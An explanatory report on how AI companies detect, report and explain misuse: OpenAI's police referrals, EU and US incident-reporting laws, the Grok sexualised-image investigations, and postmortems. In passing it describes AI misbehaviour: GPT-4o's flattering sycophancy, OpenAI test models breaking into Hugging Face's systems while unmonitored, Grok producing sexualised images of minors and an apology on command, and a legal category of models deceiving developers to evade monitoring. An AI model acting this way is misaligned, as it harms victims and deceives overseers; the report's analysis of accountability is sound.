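On October 30, 2026, OpenAI published its first quarterly figure since the shooting. It had made "over 200 law enforcement referrals" from July to September, and it said they were helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, noted how little else the company disclosed. To judge the figure, outsiders would need at least:

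- **A baseline.** OpenAI gave no total for any earlier quarter and no number of users or conversations. More referrals could mean more threats, more users, better detection or a lower threshold.
- **Countries and agencies.** A referral to a police force with threat specialists is different from one to a force that has never heard of the company. Without this information, Canadians also can't tell whether the promised direct contacts are in use.
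- **Outcomes.** OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, or how many concerned threats to specific people.
- **Errors.** These include referrals of harmless people and attackers whom the company noticed only afterwards.

The outcomes of police referrals would be hard to interpret even if OpenAI published them. If the police visit someone who then doesn't attack anyone, the referral may have prevented a killing or bothered a person who was never going to do anything. Arrests are easier to count, but they leave out cases in which a visit was enough to prevent an attack. Failures to refer a dangerous user are easier to identify, because after an attack the company can check the attacker's name against its old flags.

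OpenAI is more open about requests from the police than about its own referrals to them. For the second half of 2025, its *Report on Government Requests for User Data* lists 75 requests for the content of conversations and 10 emergency requests. OpenAI disclosed data in response to 62 of the content requests but only one of the emergency requests. In the first half of 2026, it received 146 content requests and 28 emergency requests. It could publish similar figures for its referrals without identifying anybody.

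In the post, OpenAI also promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. According to Rijo, OpenAI said the report would include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data", but it didn't commit to specific measures such as referrals by country. If Bill C-34 passes in its present form, it would require OpenAI to give the Canadian regulator the number of notifications and the agencies involved, but it doesn't explicitly require reporting on outcomes or errors.

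In the same post, OpenAI announced new limits on violent content, to begin rolling out within weeks. They differ in whom they affect:

- For everyone, ChatGPT will give less detail about past mass attacks and the people who committed them. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) lists the weapons used, how the attackers got them and detailed comparisons of the number of victims. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*, reported that age makes no difference to these limits.
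- For users whose recent chats show warning signs, it will be more cautious with any information that they could misuse.
- For users it believes to be under 18, it will restrict practical information about weapons even if the chats show no violent intent.
- For people who appear to be fixating on violence, it will be able to end the chat. After several such chats OpenAI may temporarily pause the account, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026).

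The first of these is a change of position. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT had only given information that was already public. It now plans to withhold some details of past attacks even when they are available elsewhere online. Historians and journalists will no longer get those details from ChatGPT, but they have other sources and are usually more willing to search them than a teenager who is becoming obsessed with a school shooting.

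Ending a chat and pausing an account are also useful steps between doing nothing and calling the police. A mistake only irritates the user, so OpenAI can take these steps on much weaker evidence than a referral needs. But a determined user may start again somewhere else, as the second Tumbler Ridge account showed.

### The arrest in Brazil

OpenAI supported its claim about disrupting violent plots by linking to two news reports. One was about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other came from a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC, and was about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo. Investigators accused him of using ChatGPT over two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers.

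According to Rijo, OpenAI passed information about the man to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. He spent 54 days in detention. An August 13 order released him with an electronic bracelet and banned him from approaching his son. His lawyer denies he is guilty.

If the 54 days were continuous, the arrest was around June 20, so OpenAI's referral must have come before the quarter whose total it was supposed to illustrate. The case still shows that a referral can reach the police in another country and lead to an arrest, though not that the man would have attacked anyone.

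His lawyer also complains that OpenAI handed over only what the man had typed, without ChatGPT's replies. This is the defence's claim, and the replies could have gone missing later, between the FBI and the Brazilian investigators. If it is true, the objection is serious, because the man's messages can be ambiguous without the replies. "Yes, tonight" could answer "Are you going to hurt him?" or "Shall we continue the story?" The replies could help the defence by showing that the chatbot suggested the violent theme, or help the prosecution by showing that it repeatedly told the man to get help and he ignored it.

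OpenAI has its own interest in what it discloses, because a full transcript may show that its product behaved badly, as Mother Jones alleges in the Tumbler Ridge case. If somebody seems to be in immediate danger, a company could reasonably send a short extract first, which also protects the user's privacy if the alarm is false. It should then preserve both sides of the conversation, with timestamps, and tell the police that the full record exists, because a court may otherwise have to judge the conversation from only one side of it.

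### Reports of child abuse material

United States federal law sets the threshold for reporting one kind of misuse. Online providers must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) once they know about it. NCMEC, a nonprofit, receives these reports through its CyberTipline and passes them on to the police. Canada also has a mandatory reporting law for such material.

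OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the CyberTipline in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day. Referrals for violence were far fewer, at about two a day in the third quarter.

The legal duty explains part of the gap, but the two tasks also differ. Abuse images are themselves illegal, so a reviewer has to recognise what they show, and software can often match known images automatically. The text of a threat is usually legal, and the reviewer has to predict what someone will do. The CyberTipline also gives companies one place to send reports, whereas OpenAI had to ask a provincial government how to reach the RCMP.

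The page doesn't show how many reports were mistaken or helped a child, so the larger number doesn't prove better performance. The total also depends partly on how hard OpenAI looks, since US law doesn't require companies to search for the material. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* (November 2026), OpenAI announced a new detection tool and support for police investigators, which could raise the number even if abuse doesn't increase.

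Lawmakers could create a similar reporting duty for threats of violence, but they would have to choose carefully what triggers a report. If companies had to report everything that a first reviewer found suspicious, the invented example above would produce about 12,000 reports, of which 107 would be real. Local police couldn't investigate that many properly. A specialist centre might be able to sort them if it received whole conversations and told the companies which reports were wrong.

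## Meeting legal reporting duties and answering regulators

European and US laws require AI companies to report some incidents, but these duties mostly don't cover threats that users make in private chats. The duties usually begin only after serious harm and apply to the most capable models or to a fixed list of sensitive uses. A company in the middle of a scandal may therefore have no incident to report under these laws, but still have to take down images within two days or give its records to a regulator.

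### Who must report, and by when

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, which are those for certain sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those that serve as safety components in products such as lifts. Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, in practice the most capable models, including those behind the leading chatbots.

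California's SB 53 and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act apply to developers of frontier models. California defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Latest deadline | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | National authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Seems to bind nobody until December 2027 |
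| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | In force |
| SB 53 | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to a suitable authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 1, 2026 |
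| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

Apparently no provider can owe a report under Article 73 of the EU AI Act yet, because the rules that classify a system as high-risk have not started. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template* gave August 2026 as the starting date for Article 73. That date has passed, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, now in force, delayed the obligations for many high-risk systems. Under the amended text, available in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the classification rules start on December 2, 2027, for sensitive uses and on August 2, 2028, for products.

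Article 55 has applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't add a legal duty to report, because its commitments are voluntary.

### What counts as reportable

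The AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

As Sidhu and colleagues point out, this leaves out near misses.

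California uses the term "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its trained parameters), or changes or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

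Only the last can be reportable before anyone is hurt. A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also come from the model giving expert-level help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. California's SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in much the same form elsewhere, which is similar to OpenAI's argument after the Las Vegas explosion.

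New York first planned to set its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final RAISE Act adopted California's definition. New York's 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, so a developer that operates in both states will have to meet the 72-hour deadline.

### Writing the first report

Article 55 only requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*. The precise deadlines come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can follow to show that they comply. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the reporting commitment.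 Meta isn't on the list. It must still report serious incidents if it has a model that Article 55 covers, but it has to show compliance another way.

The code's reporting deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, while Article 73's run from when it becomes aware of the incident. Those dates could be days or weeks apart if nobody knows which product made an image. Still, a signatory can't wait for proof, because the code's deadlines also apply when it suspects a link "with reasonable likelihood". It also can't avoid finding out by not looking, because it has committed to reviewing police reports, news coverage and social media posts.

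The first report must give the dates, the harm and the people affected, the chain of events, the model, the evidence that the model was involved, and the company's response. It should also include any action the company recommends to the authorities. The root cause can come later, and the company notes in the report anything it doesn't know yet.

The company then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. It must keep the documents for at least five years. When several similar incidents occur within the reporting period, the company can combine them in one report, as long as it meets the deadline for the first incident. This suits viral misuse, where it might otherwise have to file separate reports for thousands of users.

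According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing. That should make it easier to report early, since lawyers may worry that a prompt report will look like a confession. But the Commission's position wouldn't necessarily stop a victim from relying on the same facts in court.

Under Article 73, a provider must also inform the authorities before carrying out an investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this broadly, mentioning software updates, configuration changes and modified log files. An engineer who rewrites a system prompt to stop harmful outputs before the authorities are informed could therefore break the rule.

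Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before changing the system, but not to get their permission. It also allows an incomplete first report. Staff can save a copy of the system and its logs, send a short notice describing the planned change, and then restrict the product. With a template ready, this should take hours at most. It would also be good practice for companies that Article 73 doesn't cover.

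### Three cases under the definitions

The table applies the laws' definitions to the three cases below as if the laws had been in force and had covered each event. Some of the laws weren't yet in force or the events happened outside their territory, so none of the cases is a clean test.

| Case | AI Act and code of practice | SB 53 and RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Mass sexualised images | Arguable, with a 15-day deadline | No |
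| A shooting discussed with a chatbot | Not before the attack. Afterwards yes, if the model's involvement probably led to a death, with a 10-day deadline | No |
| An AI-assisted intrusion | Yes, if the breach is serious, with a 5-day deadline | No, unless the damage is catastrophic |

**Mass sexualised images.** The Grok images could count as serious harm to victims' mental health or as a breach of rules that protect their privacy and dignity. The Commission's draft guidance limits the fundamental rights category to significant interference on a large scale. The guidance covers Article 73, not Article 55, but both articles use the term "serious incident". Millions of images would be large enough in scale, but all the guidance's examples are of systems that treat people unfairly, such as a recruitment tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity. None involves users who use a product to harm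 someone else.

Harm caused by misuse can still qualify as a serious incident. The AI Act's introductory text, quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 115 Mandatory reporting of risk events*, refers to serious incidents caused by "the development or use of the model". For high-risk systems, the draft guidance would count harm from reasonably foreseeable misuse but exclude harm from unexpected use. By December 2025, xAI would have struggled to call the undressing of women unexpected, because 404 Media had reported it in May.

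It may matter more that Article 55 applies to individual models, because Grok's pictures came from an image model separate from the chatbot. The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an image generator may fall well below that. xAI could then argue that Article 55 didn't cover the image model, although it might have covered the chatbot that accepted the requests.

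If the code did apply, and xAI became aware on December 28, as it told the Canadian regulator, the 15 days ended on January 12, two days before X announced its wider restrictions. The code doesn't require companies to publish their incident reports, so outsiders can't easily tell whether xAI filed one.

When OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025, nobody had yet been hurt, so none of these definitions would have required a report. After the attack, the European deadline would have depended on whether OpenAI at least suspected that ChatGPT's involvement had led to the deaths. Under the "but for" test in the draft guidance on Article 73, a company has to judge whether the harm would probably have happened anyway. As in the Las Vegas case, it may not be able to do that within ten days, and a cautious company would report the suspicion.

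SB 53 wouldn't apply even after the attack, because the shooter killed eight other people, far fewer than the threshold, and didn't use any of the weapons the law lists. The 24-hour deadline wouldn't require a company to warn the police that a user had threatened to shoot classmates, because it applies only to critical safety incidents and such a threat doesn't count as one.

The AI Act's definition of a serious incident has no category for hacking, but the code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The AI-assisted espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 would probably qualify, since the hackers got into several organisations. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September, so a five-day deadline would have required a confidential report that month. Nobody could have been sure who the hackers were by then, but the first report doesn't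 have to name the attacker.

This campaign would fall outside all four categories in California's law. The hackers used Claude through ordinary access and didn't steal its weights. They deceived the model, but the law covers a model that deceives its developer. Nobody has reported deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

### Should the definitions be broader?

The European Commission argues in its draft guidance that a narrow definition keeps authorities from receiving a flow of reports that require no action. A broad definition can also harm users' privacy, because reports about misuse can easily end up being about individual users.

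According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, Chinese rules require providers to remove unlawful AI-generated content, adjust their models where necessary and report user misuse to the authorities. Because political speech can be unlawful in China, the reporting duty also helps the government find its critics.

People learn more from near misses than from disasters alone, because near misses are far more common. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but the AI industry has no widely adopted equivalent. Because California's threshold is 50 casualties, the state may go years without receiving a report about misuse. The code of practice partly makes up for this by requiring companies to include relevant patterns, such as data on near misses, in their later reports.

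Both American laws are poorly suited to viral misuse because their thresholds are designed for single disasters. Much of the harm from viral misuse is moderate for each victim but reaches thousands of people in a few days. Lawmakers could instead require a short report whenever a known kind of misuse increases suddenly. The number of images that Grok posted rose about fourteenfold from one nine-day period to the next, so even a crude version of this rule would have required a report. The rule would also produce false alarms whenever a company launched a popular feature. But the reports could contain only counts and a description of the company's response, with no names or chats, so users would lose little privacy.

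### What companies have promised governments

Companies can tell a government about a problem even when no law requires it. As of November 2025, the Future of Life Institute had found only two relevant public commitments among five leading Western developers. Both concern a model's capabilities rather than how someone has used it.

Anthropic had promised to notify the US government if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level required. Google DeepMind aimed to share information with authorities if a model reached a dangerous capability and posed an unmitigated risk to public safety. The institute found no such commitment from OpenAI, Meta or xAI.

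It also found that none of the five had published a framework for reporting serious incidents, although all except Meta had signed the part of the European code that requires a process for doing so. The companies may have had internal procedures, and OpenAI told the institute that it had response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. But a victim or a journalist couldn't have looked up when any of these companies would inform a government about misuse.

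The Chinese developer Z.ai described more specific arrangements in its survey response. It reported having a 24-hour communication protocol with relevant government agencies, a named incident commander and the ability to restore an older model worldwide within 12 hours. These are the company's own statements, but they are specific enough for a regulator to check.

### Duties that don't depend on an "incident"

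A company may have to act under laws on illegal content even if its misuse case falls outside the incident laws. The illegal-content laws differ in which images they cover and what they require.

The US Take It Down Act requires platforms that host users' content to remove intimate images, including realistic AI-made ones, within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. These duties took effect on May 19, 2026, after the Grok episode had peaked. A platform that deletes a post but leaves the image available at its direct URL, as X reportedly did with some images of children, would have trouble showing that it had removed the image.

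The Take It Down Act mainly covers nudity and sexually explicit conduct. Many of the Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, which can humiliate someone without falling within what the law covers. A victim may therefore have no right under this law to have such a picture removed.

The EU's new ban has a similar gap. Since December 2, 2026, the AI Act has prohibited systems that make or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of the person in sexually explicit activities, without explicit consent. A separate clause covers child sexual abuse material. On a plain reading, the ban doesn't cover a fake picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini.

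Within those limits, the ban reaches further than apps designed to undress people. It also applies to a general system if two conditions are met:

- Users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material out of it without significant technical changes.
- The system lacks reasonable safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that people have observed or reported.

Under the second condition, the company's response is part of the legal test. A company that receives reports of a trick and leaves it working is in a much weaker legal position, although one successful trick doesn't prove that a product is illegal. The company should therefore record each report, when staff tested it and what they changed. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

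The UK's Online Safety Act mainly governs how platforms handle content. Among other things, they must assess the risk of illegal content, take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering it, and remove it quickly once they know about it. But many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside the act. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that coverage depends on whether a service lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornographic material. A picture that Grok posts in a public reply is therefore easier to regulate than the same picture in a private chat.

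In September 2026, Ofcom warned technology firms that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes (Ofcom, 2026).

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires the largest platforms, including X, to assess and reduce the risks their services create, and to do so before they launch a feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The act contains something close to a duty to warn. A hosting service that becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety must promptly inform the police or judicial authorities, even if the crime hasn't happened yet. It is less clear whether a private chatbot conversation counts as hosting. If it does, a chatbot company could have to report a European user who discusses a planned shooting, which neither the AI Act nor SB 53 requires.

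### The Grok investigations

Ofcom, the UK regulator, opened a formal investigation into X on January 12, 2026. Three weeks later it determined that xAI, the company that makes Grok, was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of technology regulation. Ofcom can therefore examine how X dealt with the images Grok made, but not how xAI designed Grok. In February Ofcom announced an audit in which its researchers would use their own accounts and devices to observe how X and Grok behaved.

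Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) reports that Ofcom was still investigating X as of October 14 but had narrowed the investigation to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that unverified accounts could sometimes reach pornography behind X's age checks, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the problem immediately. Ofcom then stopped pursuing X's duties to protect children without making any findings on them, but kept the option of returning to them.

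This is a sensible way to finish the more serious part of a case sooner. It also shows companies that a quick fix can remove an issue from an investigation. But it leaves open, at least for now, whether X had broken the law before the fix.

Nine months after opening the case, Ofcom hadn't issued a provisional decision. If it issues one, X has the right to respond before a final ruling. Ofcom promised another update by the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious continuing cases, it can ask a court to order payment providers or advertisers to withdraw, or internet providers to block the site in the UK.

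The European Commission opened its own case against X on January 26, 2026, under the Digital Services Act. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of Grok's features before introducing them in the EU, an earlier step than taking down individual images. X could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The act sets no deadline for finishing such an investigation.

The Commission will have a second way to act against Grok. The July amendment made its AI Office the only enforcer of the AI Act for systems built into very large platforms, and for most systems whose developer also made the underlying model. Both descriptions seem to fit Grok on X. If people can still use it to make nude images of real people, the AI Office could investigate under the new ban. The ban applies only from December 2, so the images from last winter would mainly be evidence that the misuse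 was foreseeable.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could address xAI directly, unlike Ofcom. He announced an investigation into the company on January 14, 2026, and sent it a cease-and-desist letter two days later.

### States and prosecutors press OpenAI

Several US states subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an inquiry into the safety of ChatGPT's users. The Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI promised to respond "constructively" and pointed to its existing protections. OpenAI was then preparing to go public, so investors also had an interest in what the states might find.

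Some states, including Florida, have since sued OpenAI, and the dispute grew much larger in October, when eight attorneys general filed suits. Lawsuits like these can force a company to produce internal messages, which could show when staff knew about a danger. Neither news reports nor a company's own timeline can establish that.

On December 3, 2026, 21 prosecutors from the group Prosecutors Against Gun Violence wrote to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies after chatbots were linked to the Tumbler Ridge shooting and to suicides in Florida and Texas. ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026) reports that they asked for meetings and five safeguards. The safeguards include making chatbots withhold information that could facilitate gun violence, such as how to build an untraceable gun, having people review high-risk conversations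 about firearms, and referring serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team.

The letters also propose a "crisis protocol" for users who show an interest in firearms together with violent or suicidal intent. Once it starts, the user couldn't end it by calling the conversation a story or a role play, the kind of pretext reported in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases. But a crime writer whom the system misjudged couldn't end it that way either. Limiting the protocol to one conversation and offering a quick appeal to a person would reduce that problem.

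ABC News also noted that OpenAI has no mandatory policy of alerting the police about users who indicate they plan to harm others. OpenAI does refer some users to the police, but its staff decide which cases meet its standard. The prosecutors' letters don't change that, because they have no legal force. But they could matter later, because a company that received a specific warning in December 2026 will find it harder to argue that a similar shooting in 2027 was unforeseeable.

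### Answering an investigator

X and xAI did not comment to The New York Times, but X met Ofcom's January 9 deadline, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom launches probe into X over online safety concerns*. A company that ignores a reporter risks some bad publicity, but failing to respond to a regulator that has used its formal powers can itself be an offence. Ofcom warns that companies must answer its information requests accurately, completely and on time, or expect fines.

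When the AI Office asks for information, staff need to check whether it has sent a simple request or a formal decision. The company doesn't have to answer a simple request, but it risks a fine if its answer is wrong or misleading. A formal decision makes answering compulsory. The office can also order a company to explain its system and keep all relevant data and documents, so engineers may have to suspend automatic deletion again. If the company refuses to cooperate, daily penalties can reach 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

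A company under investigation may be able to offer commitments. The AI Office can make them binding and close the case, but it can reopen the case if the company breaks them or gave incomplete information. Engineers should therefore confirm that a proposed safeguard works before lawyers offer it.

Different authorities will ask about the same events for different purposes. Ofcom asks what X did about illegal content, a privacy regulator asks how xAI used people's photos, and an attorney general asks whether the company misled consumers. Having a separate legal team answer each one is risky because regulators publish findings and can compare the answers they receive. A date that differs between two answers will look like concealment even if it was a typing error. X and xAI told Canada that they had already blocked some sexualised images on January 8, which differed from most news reports.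 A single internal timeline, with the evidence for each entry and a note of what is still uncertain, would help a company explain such a difference when a regulator asks.

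## Publishing an account of what happened

A postmortem is a written account of an incident that gives its timeline, causes, extent and corrective actions. The timeline a company keeps for regulators is a good start on one. Victims can use a postmortem to learn what happened to them, and outsiders can use it to judge whether the announced fix addresses the cause. After viral misuse, however, a company may only post a few sentences and announce a new restriction.

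### A checklist

These eight items work both for writing a postmortem and for judging one.

1. Timeline. When did the misuse start, when did staff first see a sign of it, when did someone with the power to act find out, and when did each restriction begin? Warnings that staff missed belong here too.
2. Extent. How many outputs, accounts and victims were there, and how did staff count them? A range with an explanation is better than an exact number without one.
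3. Direct cause. Which feature, setting or change made the misuse possible? "Users broke our rules" is true of most misuse, so it can't explain why this episode happened.
4. Failed safeguards and detection. Why didn't the product refuse, and why didn't monitoring catch what got through? These failures usually need different repairs.
5. Harm. Which groups of people did the misuse hurt, how, and what has the company done for them?
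6. Corrective actions. What has the company finished, what has it only planned, and what is the date for each?
7. Unknowns. What have staff not established, and are they still trying?
8. Checking. What can outsiders test or inspect for themselves, and has anyone independent seen the rest?

The company can explain a bad decision without identifying the employee who made it, as software engineers do in blameless reviews.

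### How X and xAI explained the Grok images

On January 1, 2026, the @Grok account on X posted a note addressed to "Dear Community". The note expressed deep regret for a sexualised image of two young girls that Grok had made on December 28, admitted "a failure in safeguards" and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Newsweek's headline said that Grok had apologised. IBTimes UK's *Grok Issues Apologies After Generating Sexualised Images of Minors, Admitting 'Safeguard Failures'* (2026) called the note a "formal apology" and dated it to December 28, although the post embedded in the article is from January 1.

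Nobody at xAI had apologised. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) pointed out that a user had told Grok to "write a heartfelt apology note", which most coverage left out. When someone asked for "a defiant non-apology" instead, Grok produced one that dismissed the picture as "just pixels". Other users had it rewrite the apology in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks.

Reuters quoted another Grok reply about "lapses in safeguards" that xAI was supposedly "urgently fixing". When Reuters emailed xAI, the company replied "Legacy Media Lies", the same message it later sent AFP. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids; dril mocks Grok's "apology"* (2026) found no official acknowledgement in the feeds of Grok, xAI, X Safety or Elon Musk as of January 2. Even that article, which explained where the apology came from, began by saying that Grok had "admitted"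 to making the images.

*Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, from the newsletter The Present Age, objected that such headlines make readers think xAI has identified the problem and is addressing it. They can also mislead victims, who may wait for a fix that nobody has started. According to Techdirt, Wired's reporters watched Grok publish at least 90 images of women in swimsuits or various states of undress in under five minutes on January 6.

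Journalists had some excuse for the confusion, because Grok's account had carried both company statements and whatever users asked the chatbot to write. In July 2025, after Grok had praised Adolf Hitler, the account posted an apology that appeared to be an official statement from xAI, according to *xAI and Grok apologize for 'horrific behavior'* (2025). A company can prevent such confusion by making official statements only from accounts that the chatbot can't post to. The company can also instruct the chatbot to answer questions about a current incident with a link to the official statement.

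A company can't rely on blaming its chatbot. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot misinformed a customer about a refund. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered Air Canada to pay the customer about C$812.

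X Safety, X's official safety account, made its first statement on Saturday, January 3, six days after X and xAI say they became aware of the problem. Ars Technica's *X blames users for Grok-generated CSAM; no fixes announced* (2026) reported that the statement contained no apology for how Grok worked. (CSAM is child sexual abuse material.) X Safety wrote that it removed illegal content and suspended accounts, and warned that people who prompted Grok to make such content would "suffer the same consequences" as people who uploaded it. Lawfare, a legal affairs publication, quotes Musk making nearly the same threat.

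On January 14 Musk wrote that he was not aware of any "naked underage images generated by Grok", and added, "Literally zero." His denial covered only nudity and only what he knew, while many of the reported pictures showed children in underwear or bikinis. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that works to remove child abuse images, had also reported criminal images of children aged 11 to 13, allegedly made with Grok. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) reports both the foundation's finding and the denial.

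Musk also wrote that Grok makes images only when users ask for them. That is true of image generators in general, and it doesn't explain why Grok complied. He claimed that Grok refuses to produce anything illegal, but acknowledged that hostile hacking could sometimes cause unexpected results.

X announced its wider restrictions the same day. This was the most useful of the January statements because X explained which requests Grok would no longer fulfil and for whom. X still did not say how many images Grok had made or why. When Reuters later sent detailed questions about the material, X and xAI did not address them.

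The companies knew more than they had published. They later gave the Privacy Commissioner of Canada dates and filter workarounds that they could have published without identifying any victims.

### Deny, diminish or rebuild

Crisis communication researchers have terms for such statements. In Timothy Coombs's Situational Crisis Communication Theory, an organisation's choice of response depends on how responsible the public holds it. Popchanovska and colleagues summarise the theory's three groups of strategies. The examples in the table come from the Grok case.

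| Strategy | Forms it takes | Grok, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | Denying the problem, attacking the accuser, blaming someone else | Musk's "Literally zero", the reply "Legacy Media Lies" and, arguably, the warning to users |
| Diminish | Excuses and justifications | Musk's remark about hostile hacking |
| Rebuild | Apology and compensation | Only the note that Grok generated for a user |

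X's warning to users is a borderline case of a deny strategy. People who asked for sexualised pictures of children deserved the blame X gave them, and the warning may have deterred some of them. Such a warning becomes a deny strategy when it is the company's whole explanation. This strategy is tempting in misuse cases because the company can always blame a user.

The theory is about protecting a reputation, so it can't replace the checklist. A company can apologise sincerely without covering any of the eight items. Grok's generated note covered more of the checklist than X Safety's statement two days later, because it included a date, the girls' estimated ages and an admission that safeguards had failed. But no one at the company had checked those details, so the note wasn't evidence of what had happened.

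Popchanovska and colleagues argue that denial also prolongs harm, because it delays the information that regulators and courts need before they can force a change. This is plausible, but a company can issue a denial and still change its product. X announced restrictions on the day of Musk's denial. In 2023 OpenAI disabled ChatGPT in Italy after the country's privacy regulator intervened, while maintaining that it complied with European privacy law. A company that issues a denial may therefore still be acting on the problem, and restricting a product doesn't necessarily mean accepting responsibility.

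### Two postmortems from OpenAI

After an initial post about the GPT-4o update that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI published a much fuller account on May 2. The software developer Willison (2025) had called the initial post "relatively thin", but he compared the fuller one to a good postmortem of a service outage.

OpenAI's longer post, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), traced the flattery partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI believed that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main signal that kept flattery in check.

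OpenAI also explained why it had released the update. Automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but the company had no specific test for flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive results, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". This explanation is the most useful part of the post because it identifies a decision the company can make differently next time. OpenAI promised to let such doubts block a release even when the other results are good.

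In the post, OpenAI didn't estimate how many conversations had gone wrong or describe anyone who had suffered as a result. It listed six changes to its process but gave no dates for them. It called its explanation an "early assessment" and released no data that others could use to test it.

In August 2026 OpenAI published a more detailed account of a very different event. The month before, models it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. No user had misused a product, so the case is relevant here only because it shows how much a company can publish.

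OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) summarises a technical report and includes a timeline of 16 events between May 12 and July 19. Some of the disclosures were embarrassing. An internal team had noticed warning signs in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not see their importance. OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but not during the tests that went wrong. It also published a rule that, after the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The rule is specific enough for outsiders to ask about later.

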